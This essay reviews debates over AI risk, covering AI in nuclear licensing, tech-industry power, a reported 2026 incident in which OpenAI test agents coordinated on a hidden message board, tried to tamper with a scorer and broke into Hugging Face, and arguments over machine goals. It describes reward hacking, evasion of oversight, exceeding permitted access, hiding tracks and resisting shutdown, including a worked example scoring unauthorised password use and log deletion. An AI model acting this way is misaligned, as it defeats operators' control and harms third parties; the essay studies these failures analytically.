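A company that wants to run a nuclear plant must show a regulator what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how the plant would respond. Microsoft, Westinghouse and others now offer language models that draft the licensing documents. These companies argue that licensing delays new plants, which AI companies want to power their data centres.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) answer in *Fission for Algorithms* that engineers learn how a plant could fail by working through the safety case, the structured argument that the plant is safe. Sofia Guerra has worked with nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain for decades. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application. Guerra and Khlaaf say that nobody who needed such a description would be allowed to work on a licence.

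The AI Now Institute warns that even tiny mistakes in nuclear licensing could have "catastrophic and cascading consequences". At Three Mile Island in 1979, minor equipment failures confused operators who had too little information and training. They turned off an essential safety system, and part of the reactor core melted.

Three Mile Island also shows why most small mistakes don't end in disaster. The plant's strong containment building kept most of the radiation in. To cause an accident, a false sentence in a licence application would have to get past the company's engineers, then the regulator, and then the plant's own layers of protection. Suppose an engineer misses one subtle error in ten, and so does the regulator's reviewer. If they work independently, they will both miss one error in a hundred. If they both rely on the same language model, they will tend to miss the same errors,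 and could both miss close to one in ten.

Guerra and Khlaaf have good reason to think that several of these protections are weakening together. A May 2025 executive order gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for any new reactor and told it to reconsider its radiation standards. Some supporters of small reactors want to reduce or remove the reinforced concrete containment. Without slow licensing and thick containment, an AI drafting error that would have been harmless becomes more dangerous.

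AI Now's evidence about accuracy is weaker. It contrasts the 95 to 99 per cent reliability expected of nuclear systems with an OpenAI test of factual questions, on which GPT-4o and a version of Claude scored below 50 per cent. OpenAI chose questions that its models found hard, and both models are now old. A quiz score also isn't comparable to a safety system's failure rate. AI Now's stronger source is a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. Newer models may be able to, but the companies selling them ought to show that they can.

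Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about nuclear weapons. A model trained on confidential reactor designs could reveal them to an attacker and help a country without nuclear weapons develop its own. This seems to conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which Khlaaf co-wrote and which called AI's contribution to such weapons hypothetical. The two positions are compatible if the danger comes mainly from the data companies put into the model, since a chatbot can't leak secrets it has never received. That would be a reason to control nuclear data strictly, whatever the model's size.

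Judging by past accidents, the harm could be catastrophic. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and a 2005 international study estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed could eventually die from the radiation. But California's statute excludes plain malfunctions and lawful federal activity, so it probably wouldn't cover most American military targeting or a meltdown that began with a drafting error.

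AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in nuclear permitting. The government is moving the other way. Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, says that US Department of Energy slides describe removing human intervention altogether. Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* reports that four American reactors already use AI in daily operation, for tasks that include predicting when equipment will need repair. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told the outlet that he wasn't concerned. He may be right about maintenance, where engineers can check a prediction against the machine's condition, but it is much harder to test a safety argument about an accident that has never happened.

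### Who controls the data, the computers and the customers

Whittaker begins her account of power with advertising. Companies such as Google and Facebook offered free services, recorded what people did on them, and sold advertisers the chance to reach particular kinds of people. This gave them enormous amounts of data and the computers to process it. Neural networks are an old idea, but they became far more useful in the early 2010s, when researchers trained them on more data with faster chips. The companies that already had the data and computing power were in the best position to profit.

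A few of these companies also control how AI reaches the public, through phones, search engines, office software and cloud services. A start-up with a better model usually has to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and may depend on the same company to sell its product. Every new customer gives that company more data. Whittaker therefore sees AI as an extension of the surveillance business.

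LeCun's remedy, open models, wouldn't satisfy Meredith Whittaker. In *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, she argued that people who download a free model still need the big companies' chips and cloud services to do much with it.

Whittaker's claim about the surveillance business model fits the newer AI companies less well. OpenAI and Anthropic make much of their money from subscriptions and fees, so they have less need to sell their users' attention. Her claim about concentration is less affected, because these companies still depend on a few suppliers of computing power.

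AI Now thinks AI companies are gaining power over governments too. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and elected officials should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now do both, because governments have set no thresholds of their own and let the companies write the tests. Guerra and Khlaaf add that the same companies are buying up nuclear power and asking for confidential nuclear data. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a report with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, concludes that the technology and arms industries are merging.

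Whittaker has seen how little a company's refusal can achieve. In 2018, while working at Google, she helped organise protests against its part in Maven. Google let the contract lapse, Palantir took over much of the work, and Maven later ran Claude during the war in Iran. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI firms can limit military surveillance of Americans. What about everyone else*, companies with huge debts are unlikely to restrain the Pentagon for long. The article also points out that limits on spying on Americans don't protect anyone else, and cites the Israeli army's use of Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft did cut off some services to the Israeli unit responsible in September 2025, after newspapers reported on it.

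These refusals are hard for AI Now to judge by its own principles. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, a few executives decided which risks were acceptable in war, which Khlaaf and Myers West say technologists shouldn't do. Anthropic used that power cautiously, but another company could use it recklessly, and voters elected neither company's executives. AI Now says public bodies should set the limits. That would be more democratic, but in 2026 the government demanded fewer limits than Anthropic did.

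Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker also want laws that restrict how much personal data companies may collect and pass on. Such laws would protect people from both the companies and the state. American agencies need a warrant to demand somebody's location history but can sometimes buy it from a broker, and a model can search millions of these histories for people who attended a protest. *Mind the Gap* warns of such automated coercion without estimating how far it could go. Such coercion would be catastrophic if it helped keep a government in power permanently.

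## How deflationists read the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own research network, and a model used only for internal research drove most of the activity. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had three investigators at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their most common aim was to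 learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers. They had also read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject any answer they got by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating.

People mostly agree on these facts but disagree about whether the models "went rogue". The phrase can mean that software acted outside the limits its operators set, or that a machine with a will of its own turned on its makers. The attack clearly fits the first meaning. It was a loss of control, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion, and couldn't stop an escape it didn't know about. It was also a case of misalignment, because the agents did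 what OpenAI didn't intend. Neither term requires the agents to have minds, and deflationists object mainly to the second meaning of "went rogue".

### OpenAI's own mistakes

Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about technology and culture, blames the attack on decisions people made at OpenAI. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he points out that the company switched off the models' safeguards to see how well they could hack, and left a supposedly sealed test with an indirect connection to the internet. It also set problems that may have no solution, and gave the models no way to quit. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that came up on the message board.

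Salvaggio calls the agents a "stochastic flock", a reference to Bender and Gebru's "stochastic parrots". Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so he thinks the figure of 1,200 agents gives a false impression of variety. Running many copies might give a company more chances to catch a mistake, or it might just repeat the same mistake. In this case some copies did catch it. One wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then carried on, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it".

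With many agents, it is also likely that at least one will do something rare. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in a thousand chance of trying something forbidden, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would try it would be about 70 per cent. Once that agent had posted the idea on a message board, the others could copy it.

OpenAI's own account supports much of Salvaggio's case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what those messages meant, and testing resumed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for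 security professionals, also finds serious gaps in monitoring and governance. Salvaggio exaggerates a little. OpenAI says it reduced the models' safeguards, not that it removed them all, and its monitoring did eventually raise an alarm.

Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's own conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI might prefer that diagnosis, because an unsolved scientific problem is less embarrassing than a missed alarm. But it also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training had reinforced it. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model that cheats.

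Salvaggio explains the cheating much as safety researchers do. Developers now train models on questions whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the kinds of text that lead to right answers. He thinks a model trained this way keeps producing the same kind of text even when there is no right answer to find. Safety researchers call the result reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Salvaggio doesn't attribute a mind to the model, but he still describes the behavior as "worth worrying about".

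Several other critics take a similar position. Bender and Gebru blamed poor security for the summer's hacking incidents, and LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes superintelligent AI as an "accountability sink", something a company can blame so that no person has to answer for what happened. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* recommends ignoring words such as "goal" and "wanted" and asking only what the programs did. It still concludes that the programs often do unacceptable things that their makers can't predict. The subtitle of Archer's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) adds that "they still pose risks".

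### Cal Newport's software loops

After OpenAI published its findings, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of secret AI civilisations. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, tries to counter that picture by describing the software. An agent, he explains, is a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. It sends a language model a summary of events so far, asks for the next action, carries out the model's suggestion, and repeats. After thousands of rounds, the program may be pursuing a garbled version of its original task, much as a sentence changes in a game of telephone.

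The first version of Newport's post wrongly described the swarm as a way of managing long prompts, in which one loop hands parts of its job to smaller loops. After several readers objected, he added a correction on 1 September saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of separate loops on the same servers. These loops had different problems to solve, and OpenAI hadn't set them up to cooperate. Newport adds that the cooperation may still have been predictable, because developers had tuned the model towards it. OpenAI partly agrees, since it thinks the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training models to work in teams.

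Newport also distrusts the agents' written reasoning, which supplied the most alarming quotations. Studies have found that a model's stated reasoning can have little to do with how it reached its answer. Models are also trained on a lot of science fiction, and tend to write like its villains when a prompt reminds them that they are AI systems. Newport thinks it "borders on research malpractice" to present selected extracts as evidence of a single sentient being with evil intentions.

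This criticism applies to METR and Redwood too, because they inferred the agents' aims from the same kind of text. But they could also compare the text with what the agents did. Agents set traps to collect information about the scorer, and some ended their runs early to trigger those traps. That would make no sense as a way to steal answers, but it fits the agents' stated aim of learning how the scorer worked. Newport is right that a dramatic sentence proves little by itself, but it is stronger evidence when hundreds of agents spend days acting in line with it.

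One of Newport's readers argued, in the spirit of Daniel Dennett, that saying the agents "believed" the scorer would check their methods lets us predict that they would have behaved differently without that belief. Researchers could test this by rerunning the model in a properly sealed environment and telling half of the agents that the scorer looks only at the final answer. If those agents stopped trying to tamper with the scorer, talk of beliefs would have added something useful to a description of the loop.

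Newport blames OpenAI, writing that it "built an unreliable and dangerous system which committed a felony". He wants regulators to restrict these loops and hold companies strictly liable for the damage they cause. He also wants companies to stop the experiments, which he thinks they run to climb hacking leaderboards. But OpenAI says it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and there is no obvious way to learn what an agent can do unattended without letting one run that way. This is a reason to run the tests somewhere much safer rather than to stop them.

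One of Newport's readers imagined agents taking over an AI company's own systems, after which the company unknowingly ships a corrupted coding tool that runs on millions of computers. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called a similar disaster possible, in which one agent controls almost every consumer device. Newport's description of the loop doesn't rule out such a disaster, because a loop does whatever the model suggests, with whatever access the loop has.

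### A normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow published his theory of "normal accidents" in 1984, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in very complex systems, even under flawless management, because parts interact in ways nobody foresees. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), applies the theory to the Hugging Face attack. FAI calls the agents rogue but, unlike the alarmists, treats the attack as a familiar kind of event that society can learn from.

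FAI mainly compares the attack to the Morris worm. In November 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he meant only to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself far too often, and within hours it had disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another's phone numbers stopped it. The scare led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which started with four part-time workers. FAI concludes that an accident with a clear cause is a "gift", because it lets institutions prepare for deliberate attacks before any come.

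Perrow's theory fits this case badly in one respect, because it describes accidents at well-run organisations, whereas OpenAI had seven weeks of warnings. Perrow also drew the opposite lesson from it, that society might do better to redesign or abandon some technologies. FAI acknowledges this and answers that society may prefer an occasional accident to starting again. That is reasonable for a computer worm, but we can only learn from accidents that leave us able to respond, and an engineered pandemic might not.

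FAI is more persuasive about what comes next. OpenAI published its mistakes, but a criminal or a hostile government that built a swarm on purpose wouldn't, and its swarm would work better than one that formed by accident. FAI therefore warns lawmakers against banning whole categories of experiment instead of building teams that can respond when something escapes. This is a good answer to Newport, whose ban would bind OpenAI but not its imitators. OpenAI expects open-source models to have similar hacking abilities soon. But by FAI's own account, the worldwide network of response teams took more than 15 years to develop, and FAI doubts that we have that long.

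### Narayanan and Kapoor look for a middle ground

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 14 September 2026) presents its view of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents as a compromise between safety researchers, who mostly see a crisis of alignment, and security professionals, who mostly see companies neglecting basic precautions. The other incidents include agents that passed messages through an old wiki, and agents that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

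Deflationists side with the security professionals, calling the incidents "primarily a security story". They think OpenAI's protections were inadequate, that known methods would have prevented the attack, and that the law should make companies liable for what their agents do. But they don't think old security methods are enough, because agents keep becoming more capable and nobody has fully solved how to control them. They recommend more research into control, better tools for applying what researchers already know, and changes in how AI companies govern themselves.

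Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with safety researchers about what a rogue agent implies. In their account, safety researchers treat such an agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume that endless dangers follow from it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather identify particular dangers and defend against each one. They name cyberoffense, the use of AI to attack computer systems, as one urgent risk because agents can carry it out by themselves. This conclusion doesn't require attributing motives to the agents. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so an agent can do every step, whereas making a biological weapon requires someone with materials and a laboratory.

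Their list also includes biological risks and risks from military AI, which they left out of their 2025 analysis. Such a list is useful to a government, which can fund a defence against hacking more easily than a defence against "rogue AI". But hacking can lead to other risks, because an agent that can break into computers can reach power stations, banks and the systems meant to monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is why better computer security would do so much good. But it also means that a skilled hacking agent poses more dangers than the word "cyberoffense" suggests, so it's understandable that safety researchers struggle to list them all.

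Narayanan and Kapoor say it is plausible, though not certain, that better agents will help attackers more than defenders, and they think there is already enough evidence to justify urgent action. Hugging Face's defence illustrates the problem and partly supports their case against restricting access to AI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company had to use Chinese models because the government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit the hacking abilities of the leading American ones. The article also gives the counterargument that open models as capable as the best closed ones might help attackers even more, since nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

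### Three admissions

The Hugging Face attack came from a model that had no customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They wrote in their 2025 guide that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", a line quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*.

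Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, had made the same point in late July. In *Helen Toner* (2026), she argues that US policy concentrates on testing models before release and ignores how companies use their best systems internally. She notes that no existing policy would have required anyone to tell the public, or even the government, about the attack. She suggests testing the strongest internal models every few months, and points to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest firms. Narayanan and Kapoor's admission removes their main reason for resisting this kind of oversight, because waiting for deployment no longer makes sense.

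They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, partly because customers would abandon products that failed too often. But Hugging Face had never bought the product that harmed it, so it had no purchases to stop. It was in the position of workers injured in American factories before regulation, an example the two had used themselves. Their theory of how industries become safe therefore holds up better than their optimism about the AI industry, as long as regulators make AI companies pay for the damage they do to outsiders.

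The attack also weakens their paperclip-robot argument, which they don't list among their errors. As that argument predicts, OpenAI's agents revealed their faults on small jobs, starting in May. Staff saw some of the signs, but testing continued. Trial and error makes a technology safer only if somebody recognises the errors and has the authority to stop work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's third admission is that they underplayed what researchers call jaggedness, the tendency of AI systems to be far better at some tasks than at others that seem equally hard. As a result, they say, they underestimated how fast abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. A forecast about AI in general may therefore be right about average ability but badly wrong about the particular skill that causes harm.

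AI may have improved at hacking so quickly because a computer can check whether an attack worked, which makes the skill easy to train. If so, the next surprises are more likely to come in other fields where a computer can check the answer than in laboratory biology, where experiments are slow. That would be mildly reassuring about biological weapons. But this is only a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor's record shows how easily guesses about the next dangerous skill can be wrong.

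### What they say held up

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that many of their distinctive claims have survived, especially the continuity hypothesis, which holds that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still minor, giving society time to respond. The agents became famous when they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure on companies.

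Deflationists are right about the scale of the harm. An AI system that evades its developer's control and attacks another company has done two of the things on California's list of dangerous conduct. But the damage OpenAI describes, mainly stolen credentials and some private data, is nowhere near a billion dollars or fifty deaths.

The claim about hiding is weaker. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. When they disguised what they had done, they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, with some success. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another, though these were easily noticed tests. An agent that isn't trying to hide from people will usually do it badly, so the attack is little evidence of how well a determined one would hide.

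We also hear only about the incidents that somebody noticed. If some agents had hidden successfully, the public record would look much as it does now, with a handful of clumsy cases. The Hugging Face attack is one good example of a warning that arrived before a disaster. To show that warnings generally come first, researchers would need to search old logs for incidents that nobody caught. OpenAI has made a start by reviewing its own training runs, where it found messages from May.

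### The charge of denialism

In a late July column, published before METR's investigation, Casey Newton of Platformer accused many educated people of denying the obvious. He disclosed in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He was mostly answering strangers on Bluesky. Some had told him that the attack was a marketing stunt, others that software without agency is nothing to worry about, or that the models were only acting out the hacker stories in their training data.

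His reply to the marketing complaint is convincing. The agents broke into another company, OpenAI didn't notice for days, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. OpenAI also delayed its own training runs. He admits there is a stronger version of the complaint, that the company is making the best of a humiliating failure by presenting it as proof of how powerful its models are. Newport and Salvaggio suspect roughly this, and it is consistent with everything we know about the attack.

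On agency, Platformer comes close to the position of the more careful deflationists. Newton accepts that talking about models as if they had intentions can excuse the people who built them, but he insists that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. Salvaggio, Newport, Narayanan and Kapoor could all agree. They deny that a mind escaped, but they ask for better monitoring, strict liability or urgent work on computer defences, which suggests they accept that there is a danger.

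The charge is stronger against anyone whose explanation stops at "leaky sandboxes". Saying that OpenAI was careless suggests that a more careful company would be safe, which Toner disputes. She says it is an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods would have stopped this attack. Both claims can be true, because a method that contains today's agents may fail against better ones. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect stronger security alone to prevent similar incidents.

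In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander grants that some facts make the attack less alarming, including the missing safeguards and the way a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. But he rejects the argument that the AI was only doing what its makers had told it to do. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser also does what its makers say, he writes, and "that's how misalignment was always going to work". Language models used to seem immune because they only imitated human writing. He thinks training them to complete long tasks has brought the problem back by giving them goals based on success at the task.

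METR and Redwood's later findings support part of this. The agents kept working for a better score even though they already had the answers, as they would if they were driven to succeed at the test. But Alexander was thinking of an AI trying to succeed at its own task, and some of these agents gave up their own runs to help the others. OpenAI also found that agents adopted one another's goals. Whatever drove them was less orderly than a paperclip maximiser's goal and depended more on what other copies of the model were writing.

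Even people who use the word "rogue" set limits on it. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that the agents were rogue but not "sovereign", since they didn't copy themselves elsewhere or look for other computers to run on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) is more worried. He says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but he thinks it lacked two important things, an ambition to take full control and a view of humans as obstacles.

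### Incidents since September

The incidents continued into the autumn, including the attacks on American banks that Gary Marcus wrote about in October. In November, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quoted Russell's warning that similar losses of control "could easily occur in financial markets". Russell has feared misaligned machines for years, but one can accept this example without sharing that fear, because automated trading programs with no understanding have already caused sudden market crashes.

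The newspaper also describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. One of its agents wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

This case is harder to explain as poor security because there was no break-in and no data leaked. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis well, because OpenAI found the behaviour before it did any harm. It also fits Toner's complaint, because OpenAI can't say with confidence why its agent wrote the scripts.

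## Whether denying machine goals rules out AI takeover

The OpenAI agent that wrote scripts for copying emails could have done harm whether or not it wanted anything. A deflationist can accept that and still reject AI takeover. Unlike a theft, which may take only one bad step, seizing power takes a long campaign, and a campaign seems to need somebody who wants to win. Some critics conclude that machines can't take over because they have no goals.

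The philosopher John Searle made this argument in 2014, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra made a different version of it in October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

### Searle on machines without motives

Searle taught at Berkeley and was best known for a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which characters to pass back when people pass in notes in Chinese. His replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. The man doesn't understand the notes or his replies, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand language either.

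In October 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books, together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The main passages appear in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of superintelligence and took Bostrom's side. Searle's argument has four steps:

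1. A superintelligent computer could set out to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious, because running a program doesn't produce consciousness.
4. So superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy us.

Even if Searle is right about consciousness, which many philosophers dispute, his argument shows only that no computer will have a motive for destroying us. A computer might still destroy us without one, just as the smallpox virus killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century without having any motives.

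The Chinese room has the same problem, because Searle stipulated that its replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the people outside asked for a plan to blockade a port, they would get one as good as a Chinese admiral's, and the blockade would work just as well. The thought experiment is about whether the room understands, and Searle assumes that understanding makes no difference to its replies.

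Searle accepted part of this. He found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone they saw. Levine notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that Searle also thought people could misuse computers as they misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Robots programmed to kill could cause human extinction even if Searle's argument works and the machines could not be blamed for it.

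Searle was also answering a claim that Bostrom hadn't made. He wrote about a "maliciously motivated" superintelligence, but Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and his best-known example, the paperclip maximiser, has no malice. MIRI argues that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same mistake when he said AI would be a tool and not a threat because nobody could build a machine human enough to be malevolent.

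Stuart Russell replied to Brooks that the danger comes from machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen objective. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a program that schedules lorries only to minimise fuel and delivery time will give drivers as little rest as possible, because rest takes time and not because the program is hostile to them.

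Searle's argument does work against the kind of takeover shown in films, in which a computer becomes conscious, resents its makers and rebels. That version is worth refuting because it frightens many people.

Floridi, whose book Searle had attacked in the same review, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that digital systems can't think or know anything, and called them no cleverer than a toaster. But he thought the pressing problem was what they can increasingly achieve anyway, because we have rebuilt so much of the world to suit computers. A program that doesn't understand money can still empty a bank account if the bank runs on software.

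### Archer and Suhendra on a contradiction

Archer and Suhendra call the whole idea of rogue AI a contradiction. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. Microsoft sells AI products and is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it would benefit if people stopped worrying about rogue AI. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The steps are:

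1. People who fear rogue AI imagine an all-powerful general intelligence that obeys a command literally, however ruinous the result.
2. A general intelligence can step back and question a command when events show that the command is absurd.
3. So a general intelligence would not obey a ruinous command literally, and a system that did would not be a general intelligence.
4. So the rogue AI that people fear is a contradiction.

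Archer and Suhendra compare rogue AI with a chess engine, which can beat any person without evaluating whether the game is worth playing. It has no need to, because the rules fix its goal and every position that could arise. Outside chess, plans fail in ways nobody expected, and people then ask whether they have hit a technical obstacle or whether the plan makes no sense. Archer and Suhendra think general intelligence is the ability to ask this question.

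They think language models can't do it. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue a story somebody else began and can't notice that it has become absurd. They explain the Hugging Face attack the same way, as well as a test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. In their view, neither model rebelled, and both incidents show how far the models are from general intelligence.

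Archer and Suhendra's claim about general intelligence works like a definition. If we use the term only for systems that question absurd commands, a rogue AI can't be a general intelligence, but that doesn't show how much damage it could do. They also need to show that a system which never questions its commands will always be too weak to seize power. This is plausible, because long projects involve many surprises, and a system that couldn't adapt would get stuck.

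But a machine could adapt its methods without questioning its aims, just as a burglar who finds the front door locked may try a window without asking whether he should be burgling the house. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly showed this behaviour, since they found new ways to pursue the test when the intended way failed.

A machine that questioned its commands would not necessarily be safe either. A soldier who thinks hard about his orders may refuse to shoot civilians, but he may also join a coup. Similarly, Melanie Mitchell argues that a very intelligent machine would understand what people want, but understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it.

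"Plot extender" may be a good description of a language model, but it isn't reassuring. Henry Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, also deny that there is a mind in the machine. They compare modern AI to the Homeric epics, which bards made up afresh from stock characters and episodes at every performance. But modern AI also contains a huge amount of practical knowledge, and an AI agent can act out its story on the world. A program that continues a thriller about a bank robbery by typing commands into a real bank's computers can do harm that a printed thriller can't.

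### How a score can replace a desire

The main reply to Searle, and to others who rely on the absence of goals, is that a system that only selects actions by their scores can still behave as if it had goals.

Suppose an AI agent has to repair a customer's database. The authorised method succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The agent could also use an administrator's password without permission, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A successful repair scores 1. If the operators catch the agent using the password, it loses 1, whether or not the repair worked. Call the chance that they catch it *p*. The average scores are:

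- authorised method: 0.3
- unauthorised method: 0.9 − *p*

The unauthorised method has the higher score whenever 0.9 − *p* is more than 0.3, so a program that always selects the higher score will use the password if *p*, the chance that the operators catch it, is below 60 per cent. This explanation doesn't mention desires, beliefs or consciousness, so Searle could accept all of it.

The 60 per cent figure depends on choices the developers made. The table shows how the figure changes if they vary one choice at a time.

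| Change to the example | Chance of detection below which the unauthorised method wins |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The authorised method never works | 90% |
| The authorised method works 80% of the time | 10% |
| The operators deduct 3 for unauthorised use | 20% |
| The agent scores 0.5 for reporting that it can't do the repair | 40% |

Cheating is most attractive when a task is impossible. This is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because some of the hacking problems may have had no solution. Rewarding an agent for admitting defeat and increasing the penalty for cheating both make cheating less attractive.

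A penalty for getting caught also rewards hiding. Suppose the chance of detection is 50 per cent, so the unauthorised method scores 0.4. The agent could delete the record of its login as well. This sometimes breaks the repair, which lowers the success rate to 85 per cent, but it lowers the chance of detection to 5 per cent, so the score doubles to 0.8. An agent can hide its tracks for this reason without feeling shame or fear.

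Avoiding shutdown can raise a score in the same way. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the operators will switch a program off before it finishes, it loses a fifth of its successes, whatever the task is. Preventing the shutdown therefore raises its success rate by a quarter. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes Yoshua Bengio making the same point about self-preservation, which nobody gives a system as a goal. Bengio adds that imitation may strengthen the effect, because people write so much about survival. The article instead says that developers unknowingly told the models to resist being turned off, which avoids talk of decisions but describes the same behaviour.

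Powell, another deflationist, takes a similar position in *The Linguistic Foundations of “Agents on the Loose”*. He denies that AI agents have intentions, but he describes their tricks, such as wiping traces and leaking private data, as "competent instrumental strategies" that arise when systems have open-ended objectives and access to tools.

Current language models don't work out these sums before acting. The scores matter mostly during training, when developers reinforce whatever patterns led to high scores. If borrowing passwords usually earned high scores in training, a model becomes more likely to borrow them later, even when its actions aren't scored. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown describes an older form of reinforcement learning. One string of numbers represents the state of the world and another represents the available actions. A separate network records how well each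 move has worked over tens of millions of attempts. Brown says engineers could teach machines to "want" things this way, and he puts the word in quotation marks.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that whether a machine wants something affects what we should predict, so the question is not just about words. The essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who asked whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win and answered, "That's between you and your dictionary."

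This is partly right. A person who badly wants to win at chess might distract her opponent or bribe the referee, and Stockfish never will, so saying only that both want to win would lead to bad predictions about Stockfish. But we can explain the difference without mentioning consciousness. Stockfish considers only legal chess moves, while an agent with internet access has many more options, including illegal ones. Consciousness would matter if it allowed a system to do something that no unconscious system could, but nobody has confidently identified such an ability.

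### What the example leaves out

The example of an agent that borrows a password leaves out persistence, planning and power, and taking over a country would need all three.

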